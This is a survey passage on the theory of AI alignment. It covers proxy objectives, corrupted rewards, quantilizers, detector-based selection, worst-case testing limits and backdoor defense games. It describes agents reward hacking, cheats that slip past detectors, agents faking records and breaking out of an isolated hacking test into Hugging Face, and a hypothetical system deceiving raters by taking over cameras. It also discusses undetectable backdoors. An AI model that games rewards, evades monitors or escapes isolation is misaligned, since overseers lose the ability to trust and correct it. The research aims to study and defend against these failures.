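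One example is a railway junction with two trains and two switches. People value the four possible settings at 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0, where 0 is a crash. An agent that agrees on the first three but values the crash at 1 will always choose the crash, even though it is right about three-quarters of the settings. With 20 switches there are about a million settings, and an agent could be wrong about only one of them and still choose the crash.

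In a finite world where people consider no state perfect, any test that allows even one disagreement will accept some catastrophic proxy. Catastrophic proxies are easier to rule out when many states have the highest possible value. If 100 of 1,000 states are perfect, the agent cannot value a bad state above them, so a catastrophic proxy has to be wrong about all 100 as well as about a bad state. A test that allows disagreement on fewer than 10.1% of states therefore rules out every catastrophic proxy, provided that human value takes at least three levels.

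In a continuous world, no such test is strict enough. Suppose the researchers require that the agent's values differ from human values by more than 0.01 in fewer than one in a million sampled states. Cross and colleagues add a spike to the human value function at the worst state, so thin that samples almost never land on it. With a few other small adjustments, that worst state becomes the agent's favourite. The same construction works for any tolerance and any permitted rate of disagreement above zero.

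The theorem doesn't establish how often training would produce such a proxy. Cross and colleagues call their construction "not particularly natural" and expect that the most natural proxies to pass a strict test would be well aligned. To estimate the risk, they would need a probability distribution over the proxies that training produces, which they don't have. The theorem also lets optimization power grow without limit. A blind search would need about a million tries to hit a spike that covers a millionth of the possible states.

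They also give an example without a strange spike. A restaurant agent cares about the number of meals it serves and the satisfaction of its customers, as its owners do, but weights them differently. Even if the owners wanted a compromise, the agent may end up serving as many meals as possible and leaving its customers completely dissatisfied.

*Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) uses earlier mathematical work on Goodhart's law to argue that developers of general-purpose AI need a principled limit on optimization. Training never meets its objective perfectly, because models, data and computing time are finite, and the objective itself never fully captures what developers intend. Nobody can describe the resulting gap precisely or say in advance how much optimization would make it dangerous. This is a good reason not to rely on unlimited optimization, but it gives no value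 for the limit, and choosing one requires an assumption about the errors.

### Limited corruption

The simplest such assumption is that the proxy is never wrong by more than $\epsilon$, for any plan. A system that maximises the proxy then loses at most $2\epsilon$ of true value compared with the best plan, however hard it searches. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) considers this assumption and rejects it because realistic failures violate it. In one of its examples, an agent trained on a boat-racing game scored highly by circling in a lagoon and hitting the same targets repeatedly, while losing every race. In another, a household robot discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor, which gives it the maximum reward.

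"Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel" studies agents that move between states and observe a reward in each, which may differ from the true reward. An agent's regret is how much less true reward it earns than the best possible agent that knows the environment. If there is no limit on how the observed reward can be wrong, no agent can do well in every environment. For every environment, there is another in which each true reward $r$ becomes $1-r$, but the corruption also changes so that the agent observes the same rewards. The agent therefore behaves identically in both. Over $t$ steps, its true rewards in the two environments add up to $t$, so the more it earns in one, the less it earns in the other. Every agent's worst-case regret is therefore at least half that of the worst possible agent.

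Everitt and colleagues then limited the corruption by assuming that any states the designers have made safe have uncorrupted rewards, and that at most $q$ of the others have corrupt ones. This limit resembles the one on traitors in the Byzantine generals problem, but by itself it does not help much. Even an agent that knows about the corruption and treats observed rewards only as evidence tends to settle on the state that looks best. If that state's reward is corrupt, the agent's regret can be nearly as large as possible.

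The limit becomes useful if the agent can learn about a state without being in it. For example, the robot might ask someone in the kitchen whether standing in the shower is a good idea. If the agent can observe each state's reward from more than $2q$ others, a majority of the observations must be correct, and the agent can learn all the true rewards. Distributed computing uses the same majority argument with $2f+1$ participants, where the $f$ traitors correspond to corrupt viewpoints. A single observation from a safe state is also enough to learn a state's true reward. Limiting the number of corrupt viewpoints makes sense for faulty sensors, whose errors depend on where the agent is, but not for an evaluator who misjudges the shower from every room.

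### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor's quantilizers deal with errors in the proxy by limiting optimization. A $q$-quantilizer takes a base distribution over actions, such as the actions a person might take, and ranks the actions by the proxy. It then samples from the top fraction $q$, keeping the relative probabilities of the base distribution. With $q = 1$ it imitates the base distribution, and as $q$ approaches zero it becomes a maximiser.

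If the base distribution gives action $a$ the probability $p(a)$, the quantilizer chooses it with probability at most $p(a)/q$. Let $c(a) \ge 0$ be the hidden cost of each action, which the designer need not know. Then

$$\sum_a P(a)\,c(a) \;\le\; \frac{1}{q}\sum_a p(a)\,c(a),$$

so the expected cost is at most $1/q$ times that of the base distribution. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced Taylor's work, gives the limits as 10 times the base cost for a 0.1-quantilizer and 100 times for a 0.01-quantilizer. No other rule that keeps to the same cost limit for every possible cost function achieves a higher expected score.

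In the earlier example of a thousand plans, each plan is equally likely under the base distribution, and the disastrous plan has the highest proxy score.

| Rule | Chance of the disaster | Average true value |
|---|---|---|
| Base distribution | 0.1% | 0.49 |
| 0.1-quantilizer | 1% | 0.84 |
| 0.01-quantilizer | 10% | −0.10 |
| Maximiser | 100% | −10 |

The 0.1-quantilizer does much better than the base distribution, despite accepting ten times the risk. But a quantilizer can't reliably find anything the base distribution rarely produces. If a person would think of a brilliant plan only once in a million tries, a quantilizer needs a $q$ of about one in a million to choose it often. The guarantee then allows up to a million times the base distribution's risk, which is useful only if disasters are far rarer than one in a million under that distribution. Ordinary human actions may not be that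 safe, because they can have large, unpredictable effects, good and bad, that roughly cancel on average. A quantilizer might multiply the bad effects without keeping the good ones.

The guarantee also weakens when a system makes many decisions. If a quantilizer with $q = 1/8$ makes two decisions separately, a pair of actions that is harmful only in combination can become up to 64 times as likely as under the base distribution. Choosing from the top eighth of all pairs lowers that limit to 8 times, but requires the system to plan both decisions together. With ten separate decisions at $q = 0.1$, the limit is ten billion times. If the harms from separate decisions simply add up, the expected total harm is still at most $1/q$ times that of the base distribution. This assumption resembles the limit on correlated faults in the quantum proof, and it fails in a similar way when individually acceptable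 actions are harmful in combination.

Everitt and colleagues applied quantilizers to corrupt rewards. Their agent explores every state, then picks one at random from those with an observed reward of at least $\delta$ and stays there. If at most $q$ of $|S|$ states are corrupt, the best choice of $\delta$ gives an average regret per step of at most

$$1-\left(1-\sqrt{q/|S|}\right)^2.$$

With a million states, of which at most 1,000 are corrupt, the best $\delta$ is about 0.97. The theorem assumes that high rewards are common, which ensures that at least 31,600 states reach this level. Even if all the corrupt states are among them, the agent picks a corrupt state only about 3% of the time, and its regret is at most 0.06. The bound rises to 0.19 if 1% of all states are corrupt and to 0.53 if 10% are. The theorem also assumes that the agent can remain in any state, which Everitt and colleagues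 say is usually untrue outside toy problems. Their more general version is only for theoretical purposes because it would take too much computation.

"Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel" points out that randomising would achieve nothing if the corrupt states were randomly placed. A few random faults among a million states would rarely affect the state the agent most prefers. But in the boat race and shower examples, the agent prefers the corrupt states because the corruption makes them attractive.

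### Selection against a detector

Developers can also build a detector for bad behaviour and discard whatever it flags. This works well if they use the detector once, on behaviour that nobody has selected. If they use it to decide which behaviour to keep, they also select the errors it misses.

Suppose an AI agent attempts a hard programming task. Each attempt has a 0.1% chance of producing an honest solution and a 20% chance of producing a cheat that passes the program's tests. Otherwise it fails. A detector catches 99% of cheats and never flags an honest solution, so the chance of an undetected cheat on a single attempt is only 0.2%. But if the developer runs the agent until an attempt passes both the tests and the detector, two-thirds of the accepted programs are cheats. Without the detector, more than 99% would be cheats, so the detector helps, but far less than its catch rate suggests.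 If the task were easy enough that 10% of attempts produced honest solutions, only 2% of the accepted programs would be cheats.

Training on the accepted attempts makes the problem worse. If the agent learns to reproduce them in the same proportions, two-thirds of its new attempts are cheats, nearly all of a kind the detector misses. The detector caught 99% of this agent's cheats before training and now catches almost none. The agent need not intend to deceive anyone, because training reinforces whatever passes. An agent that anticipates a check can adapt even faster, as some of the agents in the Hugging Face incident did when they faked entries in their records. A detector does not cause this shift if the developer uses it only for monitoring, and never to choose which attempts to keep or train on.

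Physical noise does not respond to its detector in this way. A quantum computer's decoder uses measurements to work out which errors have occurred. If it misreads a pattern of faults, it will do so each time the pattern appears, but its mistakes do not make the pattern more common. Even in Kalai's conjecture, the noise depends on the computation and not on what the decoder misses. Engineers can therefore measure the noise and then use the results to choose a better decoder. A developer who trains an AI system against a detector has to measure its error rate again after each round of training, and needs a different detector to do it.

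## Is good average behaviour enough, or must the worst case be covered?

A developer who keeps measuring and retraining an AI system can correct errors after they appear. That is enough if a coding assistant writes clumsy comments until the next update, but not if a bank's assistant has published its customers' records. An average-case guarantee limits expected harm over a stated distribution of inputs, while a worst-case guarantee holds for every input or adversary in a stated class. Learning theory has many guarantees about average performance, but most assume that no single mistake does too much harm.

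### When no single decision matters much

In 2021, Christiano made this assumption explicit in a low-stakes version of the alignment problem. In this version, a small number of decisions cannot do serious harm before the developer retrains the system, so only average behaviour over long periods matters. A later safety argument based on debate between AI systems relies on the same assumption.

Suppose the system makes $T$ decisions. Let $U_t(y)$ be the expected utility, a measure of how well things turn out overall, if the system gives output $y$ at decision $t$ and every later decision is aligned. Let $\rho$ be the largest difference that a single decision can make to this utility. Let $k$ be the delay before retraining takes effect, so that the developer can train on all the data up to decision $t$ before the system makes decision $t+k$. The goal is a total utility within

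$$O(\rho k\sqrt{T})$$

of what an aligned model would achieve, where the $O$ leaves out a constant factor.

To see where this comes from, start with a run in which every decision is aligned, and replace the aligned outputs $y_t^*$ with the system's actual outputs $y_t$, one at a time. The total loss is the sum of the losses at each replacement:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left[U_t(y_t^*) - U_t(y_t)\right].$$

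In online learning, the theory of systems that learn while they act, a sum like this is called regret. If the training problem is convex (roughly, bowl-shaped), gradient descent keeps the regret to about $\rho\sqrt{T}$. The loss remaining after $t$ decisions shrinks roughly like $1/\sqrt{t}$, and these losses add up to a multiple of $\sqrt{T}$. The delay $k$ matters because a mistake can recur until retraining corrects it. The convex bound holds even if an adversary chooses the inputs, so new kinds of input cause only a temporary loss. The error budget here limits the harm from each decision, but not the frequency or pattern of errors.

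With a million decisions, $\sqrt{T}$ is 1,000. The table measures harm as a share of the total value at stake and sets the constant factor to 1.

| Most that one decision can cost | Delay in decisions | Limit on the total loss |
|---|---|---|
| One millionth | 1 | 0.1% |
| One millionth | 100 | 10% |
| One thousandth | 1 | 100% |
| Everything | 1 | 100,000% |

The limits in the last two rows guarantee nothing, because losses can't exceed the total value anyway. Counting decisions one by one can mislead, because all copies of a model usually share its flaws, so it is more realistic to treat everything the copies do between two updates as a single decision. If the developer retrains daily for a year, and no day's loss can exceed 1/365 of the year's value, the limit is about 5%.

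Christiano acknowledged two gaps in the argument. First, the theorem does not apply to neural networks because they are not convex. He expected something similar to hold in practice when compared with the best model that training can find, but that requires an aligned model to be about as easy to find as a misaligned one. Second, the argument needs an objective that measures $U_t$, which nobody can compute when a decision's effects take years to appear. A perfect record of small decisions might therefore be unattainable even in this setting, and Christiano thought that AI could still cause enormous trouble as the world deteriorated in a thousand small steps that people couldn't understand.

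### An assumption about the environment

The low-stakes assumption restricts the environment, whereas many alternatives restrict the AI system, for instance by assuming that it is trying to earn the true reward. In the discussion of the proposal, Christiano argued that this makes the assumption fairer, because researchers choose the AI system as part of their solution and could satisfy an assumption about it by definition, leaving the hard part unsolved. They have much less freedom to redefine the environment.

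A reader objected that the low-stakes setting also assumes away much of the difficulty of building a system that is part of the world it acts on. The setting allows the system to shift its designers' preferences gradually, but rules out tampering with the reward or taking over the training process. Christiano answered that some real problems have low stakes, and that if a proposed algorithm creates high stakes internally, the algorithm is at fault. He conceded that the definition isn't entirely fair, because $U_t$ depends on the training procedure. The reader came to agree that restricting the environment is cleaner, and also liked that the reward only has to be right on situations that actually arise.

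Whether an environment has low stakes still depends on what the AI system can do in it. Permission to run code is fairly harmless unless the model can find security holes. OpenAI's hacking test was meant to keep each agent isolated, so its stakes seemed low. They were higher because the agents were able to communicate and break into Hugging Face.

### When one mistake is enough

A regret bound can guarantee low average regret and still permit catastrophe. Over $T = 1{,}000{,}000$ decisions, a total regret of $\sqrt{T}$ averages 0.001 per decision. If that is a 0.1% chance of catastrophe each time, the chance of avoiding catastrophe throughout is $0.999^{1{,}000{,}000}$, which is less than one in $10^{400}$.

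Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, therefore replace the sum with a product. If $\mu_t$ is the chance of avoiding catastrophe at step $t$, given that none has happened yet, the agent tries to maximise

$$\prod_{t=1}^{T}\mu_t.$$

The agent can't safely learn by trial and error here because any untried action could be fatal. It can instead ask a mentor, who shows it what to do in the current situation. Plaut and colleagues also assume that the mentor's action in one situation is nearly as safe in a similar one. The loss of safety is at most $L$ times the distance between the two situations, for some constant $L$.

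Even with this assumption, an agent that asks for help in only a vanishing share of cases is almost certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case. But if the mentor's rule also comes from a class that an agent could learn in the ordinary setting, where mistakes are recoverable, an algorithm can keep its total extra risk over the mentor's as low as desired over a long enough run, while the share of decisions that need help falls towards zero.

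*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) builds on this result. Its agent acts on its own in situations similar to ones it has already asked about, and asks for help in the rest. Both works need a mentor who is safe to copy and a measure of similarity that separates dangerous situations from safe ones. The second requirement is hard to meet for language models, because adding "not" to an instruction can reverse its meaning.

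### What clean tests can establish

Without a mentor, a developer might try to establish safety by testing. To keep the total risk below 1% over a million decisions, the chance of catastrophe per decision has to be about $10^{-8}$. This is enough however the failures are correlated, because the chance of at least one failure is at most the sum of the individual chances. Clustering makes it less likely that any failure occurs at all, although it stops voting from working.

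If the true failure rate is $p$, the probability of seeing no failures in $N$ independent tests is $(1-p)^N$. This drops to 5% when $p$ is about $3/N$, so after $N$ clean tests the developer can be 95% confident only that the rate is below about $3/N$. After a million clean tests, the rate could still be three in a million. At that rate, a million real decisions would have a 95% chance of including a failure. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below $10^{-8}$ takes about 300 million clean tests. For a target of one failure in a billion, *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) calculates that about three billion are needed.

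Tests are much more informative about common failures than about rare ones. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) asks how well a clean result, meaning no harmful answers, distinguishes a model with a given rate of harmful answers from one with half that rate. Suppose the two are equally likely before a test of 520 prompts. If their rates are 1% and 0.5%, a clean result lowers the probability of the worse model from 50% to about 7%. If their rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, the probability falls only to 43%. Even with 100,000 prompts, a clean result cannot halve the odds of the worse model if its rate is below about 1.4 in 100,000. At a rate of $10^{-8}$, halving the odds would take about 140 million prompts.

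Kaur also shows how a better test could reduce the number of trials needed. If a team of testers gets harmful behaviour out of 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones, one failed attempt cuts the odds that a model is unsafe to a ninth of their previous value. The same reduction would take about 4,400 ordinary prompts at a harm rate of 0.1%. A team that succeeds against 90% of both kinds of model provides no evidence when it fails. A developer would need models already known to be safe or unsafe to tell which kind of team it has, and such models are hard to get for failures nobody has seen.

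*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) assumes that a developer can fix or plan for each kind of failure once it has appeared, so the remaining danger is a new kind. Biologists face the same problem when they estimate the chance that the next animal they catch belongs to a species they have not yet caught. Good and Turing's classic estimate is the share of animals caught so far that are the only one of their species. If 20 kinds of failure have each appeared exactly once in 10,000 sessions, the chance that the next session brings a new kind is about 0.2%.

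A developer who recalculates such a limit after every session and stops as soon as it looks low enough is more likely to be misled by chance. Li and colleagues construct a limit that holds at all times simultaneously with a chosen probability, so stopping early does not invalidate it. On records of real coding agents, it was tighter than a standard estimate corrected for repeated checking. But certifying a rate of $10^{-8}$ would still take hundreds of millions of sessions. The method also requires a reliable way to recognise a failure, and test tasks that either follow the same distribution as real ones or differ from it in a known way.

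Extrapolation can also reduce the number of tests needed. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) estimates how likely each test question is to produce a bad answer, even when the chance is tiny. It then uses the highest estimates to predict the risk from the worst question in a deployment up to a thousand times the size of the test set. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) reports similar forecasts that were reliable when 7,725 harmful requests were split at random, with 30% used for testing and 70% for deployment. The requests consisted of 309 questions, each paraphrased 25 ways, so versions of the same question probably fell on both sides. Extrapolation assumes that the worst cases lie on the same curve as the milder ones, which may not hold for a failure triggered by only one exact phrase. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* did not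 study what happens when the kinds of question change, and none of these methods corrects for a model that behaves differently when it detects that it is being tested.

### The case for assuming the worst

In *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI, gives a simple reason not to rely on failures being rare. A program that reads one kilobyte of input has about $10^{2400}$ possible inputs. Suppose $10^{100}$ of them make it misbehave. Random inputs arriving at a billion per second would not hit one before the end of the universe, but an intelligent attacker who understands the program might find one. Yudkowsky adds that optimization matters more than hostility, since any process that selects for unusual states can reach them.

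He recommends relying on fewer assumptions rather than adding more defences. A programmer who worries about stolen passwords might encrypt the password file and hide the key elsewhere on the disk, then encrypt that key and hide a second one, and so on up to seven keys. An attacker who can read the whole disk gets all seven at once, which is a common-cause failure. A better design stores only a scrambled version of each password, which can be used to check a password but can't be turned back into one, so the system no longer has to assume that nobody will read the disk.

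In *My research methodology*, Christiano uses worst-case reasoning to look for training methods that avoid what he calls egregious misalignment, in which an AI system deliberately deceives people and resists correction. He proposes a method, tries to think of a plausible story in which it fails, and changes the method or looks for a flaw in the story. For example, suppose people train an AI system by rating videos of the futures it predicts for its plans. A system that understands the world better than its raters might choose a plan that secretly takes over the cameras and shows the raters a pleasant fiction. Christiano doesn't know whether this would happen, but he rejects the method because it plausibly could.

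Christiano expects looking for failure stories to be faster than experiments in some respects, because one plausible story can rule out a method and simple, extreme examples are easy to reason about. A method that survives might also work for AI systems that nobody can yet describe. A commenter on *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment* similarly wrote that the worst case is often far easier to think about than realistic ones. Christiano put the chance of finding a method without a plausible failure story at 25–50%. He did not expect a proof of safety even for such a method, and he listed feasibility among his biggest concerns.

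This approach also depends heavily on what counts as "plausible". When every method seems to fail, Christiano may add an assumption about the world and discard the stories that violate it. One reader noted that under a loose standard of plausibility, his approach requires protection against anything physically possible, while under a strict one it comes close to planning for the typical case. The quantum proofs depend on the same choice, but their assumptions specify in advance which faults the adversary may cause.

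### When worst-case reasoning goes wrong

Buck Shlegeris's *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment* argues that researchers often confuse different reasons for pessimism. If an AI system is already misaligned and looking for a way past its overseers, closing 999 of 1,000 loopholes achieves little, because it can use the last one. But the training process is not an adversary. If one in a million of the models that training could produce would be dangerous, and training does not favour those models, the chance of getting one is one in a million. The risk then depends on how common dangerous models are, and showing that one exists proves very little.

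This is a good objection to treating every counterexample as a prediction. It applies to the proxies that Cross and colleagues constructed, which pass strict tests but which training might almost never produce. It is weakest in assuming that training doesn't favour dangerous models. Training selects for high scores, and if dangerous models score higher, as cheats that a detector misses do, they will be much more common among trained models than among all possible ones.

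Worst-case reasoning can also discard the structure that makes a problem solvable. The standard example is the simplex method, in use since 1948. It solves linear programs, which ask for the best value of some quantity under a set of linear limits, such as the most profitable mix of products a factory can make with its materials. The limits define a flat-sided shape with one dimension for each variable, and the method moves from corner to corner until no neighbouring corner is better. In practice, the number of steps grows roughly in proportion to the problem's size. But in 1972 Klee and Minty constructed problems with $d$ variables on which the method can visit all $2^d$ corners, which takes more than $10^{30}$ steps for 100 variables.

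Averaging over random problems gives much better results, but real linear programs have recognisable structure and random ones do not. Spielman and Teng (2001), in *Smoothed Analysis of Algorithms*, combined the two approaches. An adversary chooses the problem, and then small random noise changes its numbers. If $T(x)$ is the running time on problem $x$, $g$ is random noise from a bell curve and $\sigma$ sets its size, the three measures are

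$$\max_x T(x), \qquad \mathbb{E}_x[T(x)], \qquad \max_x \mathbb{E}_g[T(x+\sigma g)],$$

for the worst case, the average case and the smoothed case. As *Smoothed Analysis of Algorithms* explains, the smoothed measure is the highest peak that remains after one blurs the graph of running times. Narrow spikes disappear, while broad regions of difficulty stay.

Spielman and Teng proved that the smoothed running time of a simplex method grows only as a polynomial in the size of the problem and in $1/\sigma$. Their first bound was enormous, of order $\sigma^{-30}d^{55}n^{86}$ for $n$ limits. Bach and Huiberts (2025), in *Optimal Smoothed Analysis of the Simplex Method*, reduced it to

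$$O\left(\sigma^{-1/2}\,d^{11/4}\,(\log n)^{7/4}\right)$$

steps and showed that the dependence on $\sigma$ is close to the best possible. For 100 variables, 200 limits and $\sigma = 0.01$, leaving out constant factors, the first bound comes to about $10^{368}$ and the new one to about 60 million. The first was worse at this size than the $10^{30}$ steps of Klee and Minty's example, so it took more than two decades of work to turn a proof that the method is efficient in principle into numbers anyone could use.

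Smoothed analysis may not explain the method's success. Bach, Black and colleagues (2025) point out in *Beyond Smoothed Analysis* that fewer than 0.1% of the entries in most practical linear programs are non-zero, whereas the noise makes every entry non-zero. If the noise leaves the zeros unchanged, at least one common version of the method still takes exponential time on some examples. The noise also changes each entry independently, and real problems may be too sensitive to such changes. In one real problem, independent changes of 0.1% to the coefficients of a constraint made the original solution violate it by 150% on average. The theory predicts that the method runs faster on noisier data, yet software manuals recommend entering data as precisely as possible.

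Bach and colleagues therefore want researchers to learn how an algorithm works in practice, from source code, manuals, experiments and interviews, before choosing assumptions for a proof. Otherwise, they argue, researchers can base a theorem on whatever assumption makes the mathematics convenient. Alignment researchers could work in the same order, but they would need to know far more about how trained models fail than they can learn from the tests described so far.

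### Small random perturbations of a trained model

Adding noise at different places in a trained model would remove different kinds of failure. The most obvious place is the input. Suppose a model does something harmful whenever it reads one exact phrase of 20 words, and random noise changes 5% of the words in every prompt. The phrase stays intact 36% of the time, so an attacker would need about three attempts. Reducing that chance to $10^{-8}$ would require changing 60% of the words, which would also ruin ordinary prompts. If any paraphrase of the request also triggers the harm, changing individual words may not help at all.

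Noise has proved more useful in learning from a mentor. Suppose a robot has to learn the distance at which its mentor brakes. An adversary who controls every situation exactly can keep choosing distances closer and closer to the unknown limit, so the robot never finishes learning. Plaut and colleagues get a positive result for such rules if the adversary controls only the distribution of situations and can't make any set of them more than $1/\sigma$ times as likely as under uniform random choice. A quantilizer puts the same kind of limit on its own actions. Limiting the adversary this way may be reasonable for a robot whose surroundings vary naturally, but not for a chatbot, because an attacker can type an exact sentence.

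Noise could also enter through training. A developer might fix the data and the objective, vary only the random starting point, and measure how often the resulting model is dangerous. That would reveal failures that depend on an unlucky start, but a flaw in the objective would appear in every run. Noise could instead be added to the finished model's weights, but a model could learn to preserve a harmful habit despite the noise, just as the hardened models of McCourt and colleagues learned to work around random faults.

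The noise might even come from the world. In the construction by Cross and colleagues, the agent's favourite state is a disaster so narrow that random tests almost never find it. If unpredictable events pushed the world off the agent's target by more than the width of that state, the agent would rarely reach it. But a capable agent could see where the world had ended up, correct its aim and try again. The adversary in smoothed analysis cannot do this, because it must choose the problem before the noise is added.

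## What can be proved when a hidden fault in a model is limited in advance?

Random noise is also behind one of the few proofs that protect a trained model against deliberate attack. In 2013, researchers found that changes too small for a person to notice can make an image classifier mislabel a picture. Attackers soon got round most of the early defences, so researchers looked for certified robustness, a proof that no change below a stated size can alter the answer. In randomized smoothing, which Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter analysed in 2019, the classifier labels many noisy copies of a picture and the most common label wins. Suppose that the noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$ and that the winning label has probability $p$, which is above one half. Then no change smaller than

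$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

can make another label win, where $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ is the value that a standard bell curve stays below with probability $p$. With $\sigma = 0.5$ and $p = 0.99$, $R$ is about 1.16. The size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in colour values, which run from 0 to 1. Turning one pixel from black to white is a change of 1.73, so the proof doesn't cover it.

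Gilmer and co-authors objected in 2018 that real attackers rarely need to keep their changes small. Someone trying to get a banned picture past a filter can crop it or add a border. The theorem still holds, but it gives little protection to a language model, whose attackers can write a completely new prompt.

*Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) instead lets the attacker change the model itself, but only on a small fraction of inputs.

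### A game with a random trigger

A backdoor is a change to a model that alters its behaviour only on rare inputs, called triggers. Christiano and his co-authors studied backdoors at the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit he founded. They treat backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment, the possibility that a model behaves well in training so that it can misbehave later. The functions in their game output 0 or 1 and all come from a known class $\mathcal F$, such as neural networks of a certain size.

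1. The attacker chooses a probability distribution $D$ over inputs and an original function $f$ from the class.
2. A random draw from $D$ picks the trigger $x^*$.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function $f^*$ from the same class. It must give a different answer from $f$ on the trigger, but may differ from $f$ on at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of inputs drawn from $D$.
4. A coin toss decides whether the defender receives $f$ with a fresh random input or $f^*$ with the trigger. The defender has to tell which.

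The defender gets a full description of the function and can run it on random inputs, but never sees the other function. The attacker knows the defender's method. For an error budget $\varepsilon$, a class is $\varepsilon$-defendable with confidence $1-\delta$ if some method wins with probability at least $1-\delta$ against every attacker.

The game depends on the order of the first three steps. Consider the functions on strings of 20 bits that return 1 on a single input and 0 on the other million or so. Suppose the attacker could see the trigger before choosing $f$. The attacker could then choose an $f$ that returns 1 on the trigger and an $f^*$ that returns 1 on some other random input, in effect removing a backdoor instead of adding one. These functions differ on only two inputs in a million. But however the coin lands, the defender receives a function that returns 1 in a random place,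 together with an unrelated random input, and could do no better than guess even with unlimited computing power.

Under the actual rules, the attacker has to choose $f$ first. The random trigger is then almost certainly an input on which $f$ returns 0, so $f^*$ has to return 1 there. The defender can reject whenever the given function returns 1 on the given input, and will raise a false alarm only about once in a million games.

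### Voting among retrained models

How well a defender can do in general depends on the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension of the class. This is the largest number of inputs on which functions in the class can produce every possible pattern of answers. The functions in the example have VC dimension 1, because they can answer either 0 or 1 on any one input, but no single function answers 1 on more than one input. Classes with a higher VC dimension take more examples to learn. For neural networks, the VC dimension is similar to the number of parameters.

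Christiano and colleagues prove that for a class with VC dimension $d$, the highest confidence any defender can guarantee is

$$\max\left(\tfrac12,\; 1-\Theta(d\varepsilon)\right),$$

where $\Theta$ leaves out constant factors. The confidence therefore tends to 1 exactly when $\varepsilon = o(1/d)$, which means that $d\varepsilon$ shrinks to zero.

To win, the defender tries to work out what the original function would have answered on the input in question. The defender collects a random sample of inputs with the given function's answers and uses a learning method to predict the answer from that sample. The defender does this several times, each with a fresh sample, and takes the majority prediction. If it differs from the given function's answer, the defender rejects.

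The samples must be large enough to learn from, but small enough that most contain none of the altered inputs. A sample of about $1/(5\varepsilon)$ examples contains no altered inputs at least 80% of the time. For $d = 1{,}000$ and $\varepsilon = 10^{-6}$, each sample has 200,000 examples, and the best learning method errs on at most 0.5% of random inputs. With enough votes, the defender's chance of losing is provably at most about $15d\varepsilon$, which is 1.5% here.

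More votes can't reduce this much further. They overcome contaminated samples because contamination occurs independently. But all the votes concern the same input, and if that input is hard to predict, most of them may be wrong together. The proof also needs a random trigger here, because the learning method's 0.5% error rate is an average over random inputs. It applies to the trigger only because the attacker chose $f$ before the trigger was drawn. An attacker who could choose the trigger would pick an input that the method usually gets wrong.

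No other method can do much better. Take $d$ inputs on which the class can produce every pattern of answers, and let $f$ be a random pattern. Give each input probability $\varepsilon$, except for one that gets all the remaining probability. With probability about $d\varepsilon$, the trigger is one of the rare inputs. If the attacker reverses the answer on that input alone, the result is another random pattern, so the defender can only guess whether the answer was reversed.

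This resembles a threshold theorem in some ways. It covers every backdoor within the error budget, and defence fails once $\varepsilon$ gets close to $1/d$. As in a circuit, error is clearly defined, here as any departure from $f$. But $1/d$ shrinks as models grow, whereas a quantum threshold is a fixed number. With a VC dimension of a trillion, the backdoor would have to affect far fewer than one input in a trillion for the defence to work. Redundancy also achieves less than it does below the quantum threshold, because no number of votes can bring the defender's failure rate below the order of $d\varepsilon$.

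### Defenders with limited time

The learning method in this proof takes exponential time, so Christiano and colleagues also ask which classes a defender can protect in polynomial time when $\varepsilon$ is small enough. If an algorithm can learn the class efficiently from random examples, the defender can use that algorithm in the same vote. Efficient learning is not necessary for defense, since they also construct a rather artificial class that is easy to defend but impossible to learn efficiently.

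Decision trees are a more natural example of a class that is easier to defend than to learn. A decision tree checks one bit of the input at a time and follows branches until it reaches a leaf, which contains the answer. Suppose all inputs are equally likely and the trees have at most 1,000 leaves. A leaf reached after $k$ checks receives a fraction $2^{-k}$ of the inputs, so fewer than one input in 2,000 reaches a leaf that takes more than 20 checks.

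If the trigger reaches a leaf at depth $j$ in the original tree and at depth $k$ in the backdoored tree, the two trees disagree on every input that matches the trigger on the bits checked along both paths. These inputs make up at least a fraction $2^{-(j+k)}$ of all inputs. If $\varepsilon$ is below $2^{-40}$, or about one in a trillion, at least one of the two leaves must be deeper than 20. Because the trigger is random, it is very unlikely to reach a leaf that deep in the original tree. The defender can therefore run the given tree once and reject the input if it reaches a leaf deeper than 20.

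This takes far less time than learning the tree. It examines how the tree arrives at its answer instead of comparing answers on many inputs. Christiano and colleagues call such a defence "mechanistic".

Polynomial-size Boolean circuits, which are about as expressive as neural networks, are not efficiently defendable under two cryptographic assumptions. The first is that some functions are easy to compute but hard to invert. The second is that programs can be obfuscated so that no efficient observer can tell apart the obfuscated versions of two programs with the same behaviour. Under these assumptions, an attacker can change a circuit's answer on the trigger alone, and any polynomial-time defender will do at most negligibly better than a coin toss.

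A defender with unlimited time would almost always win this game, because the backdoor changes the output on only one of the $2^n$ possible $n$-bit inputs. That is the smallest error budget that still allows a backdoor, but a realistic defender can't exploit it. No one yet knows whether this also holds for shallow circuits, whose depth grows only with the logarithm of the input's length. An obvious mechanistic defence, looking for gates that receive unusual inputs, can fail, because Thomas Read found a formula with a backdoor on one input in which every gate receives each possible pattern at least one time in eight.

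### Backdoors that inspection cannot find

The defender in the game examines a particular input because examining the model alone may reveal nothing. In 2022, Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir showed that an attacker can plant a backdoor in certain simple networks that no efficient defender can detect, even with access to all the weights. Anyone with the backdoor's secret key can change the network's answer by altering an input slightly. Their paper also gives a defence that averages the running model's answers over random changes to the input, as randomized smoothing does. It works only for models that satisfy a smoothness condition.

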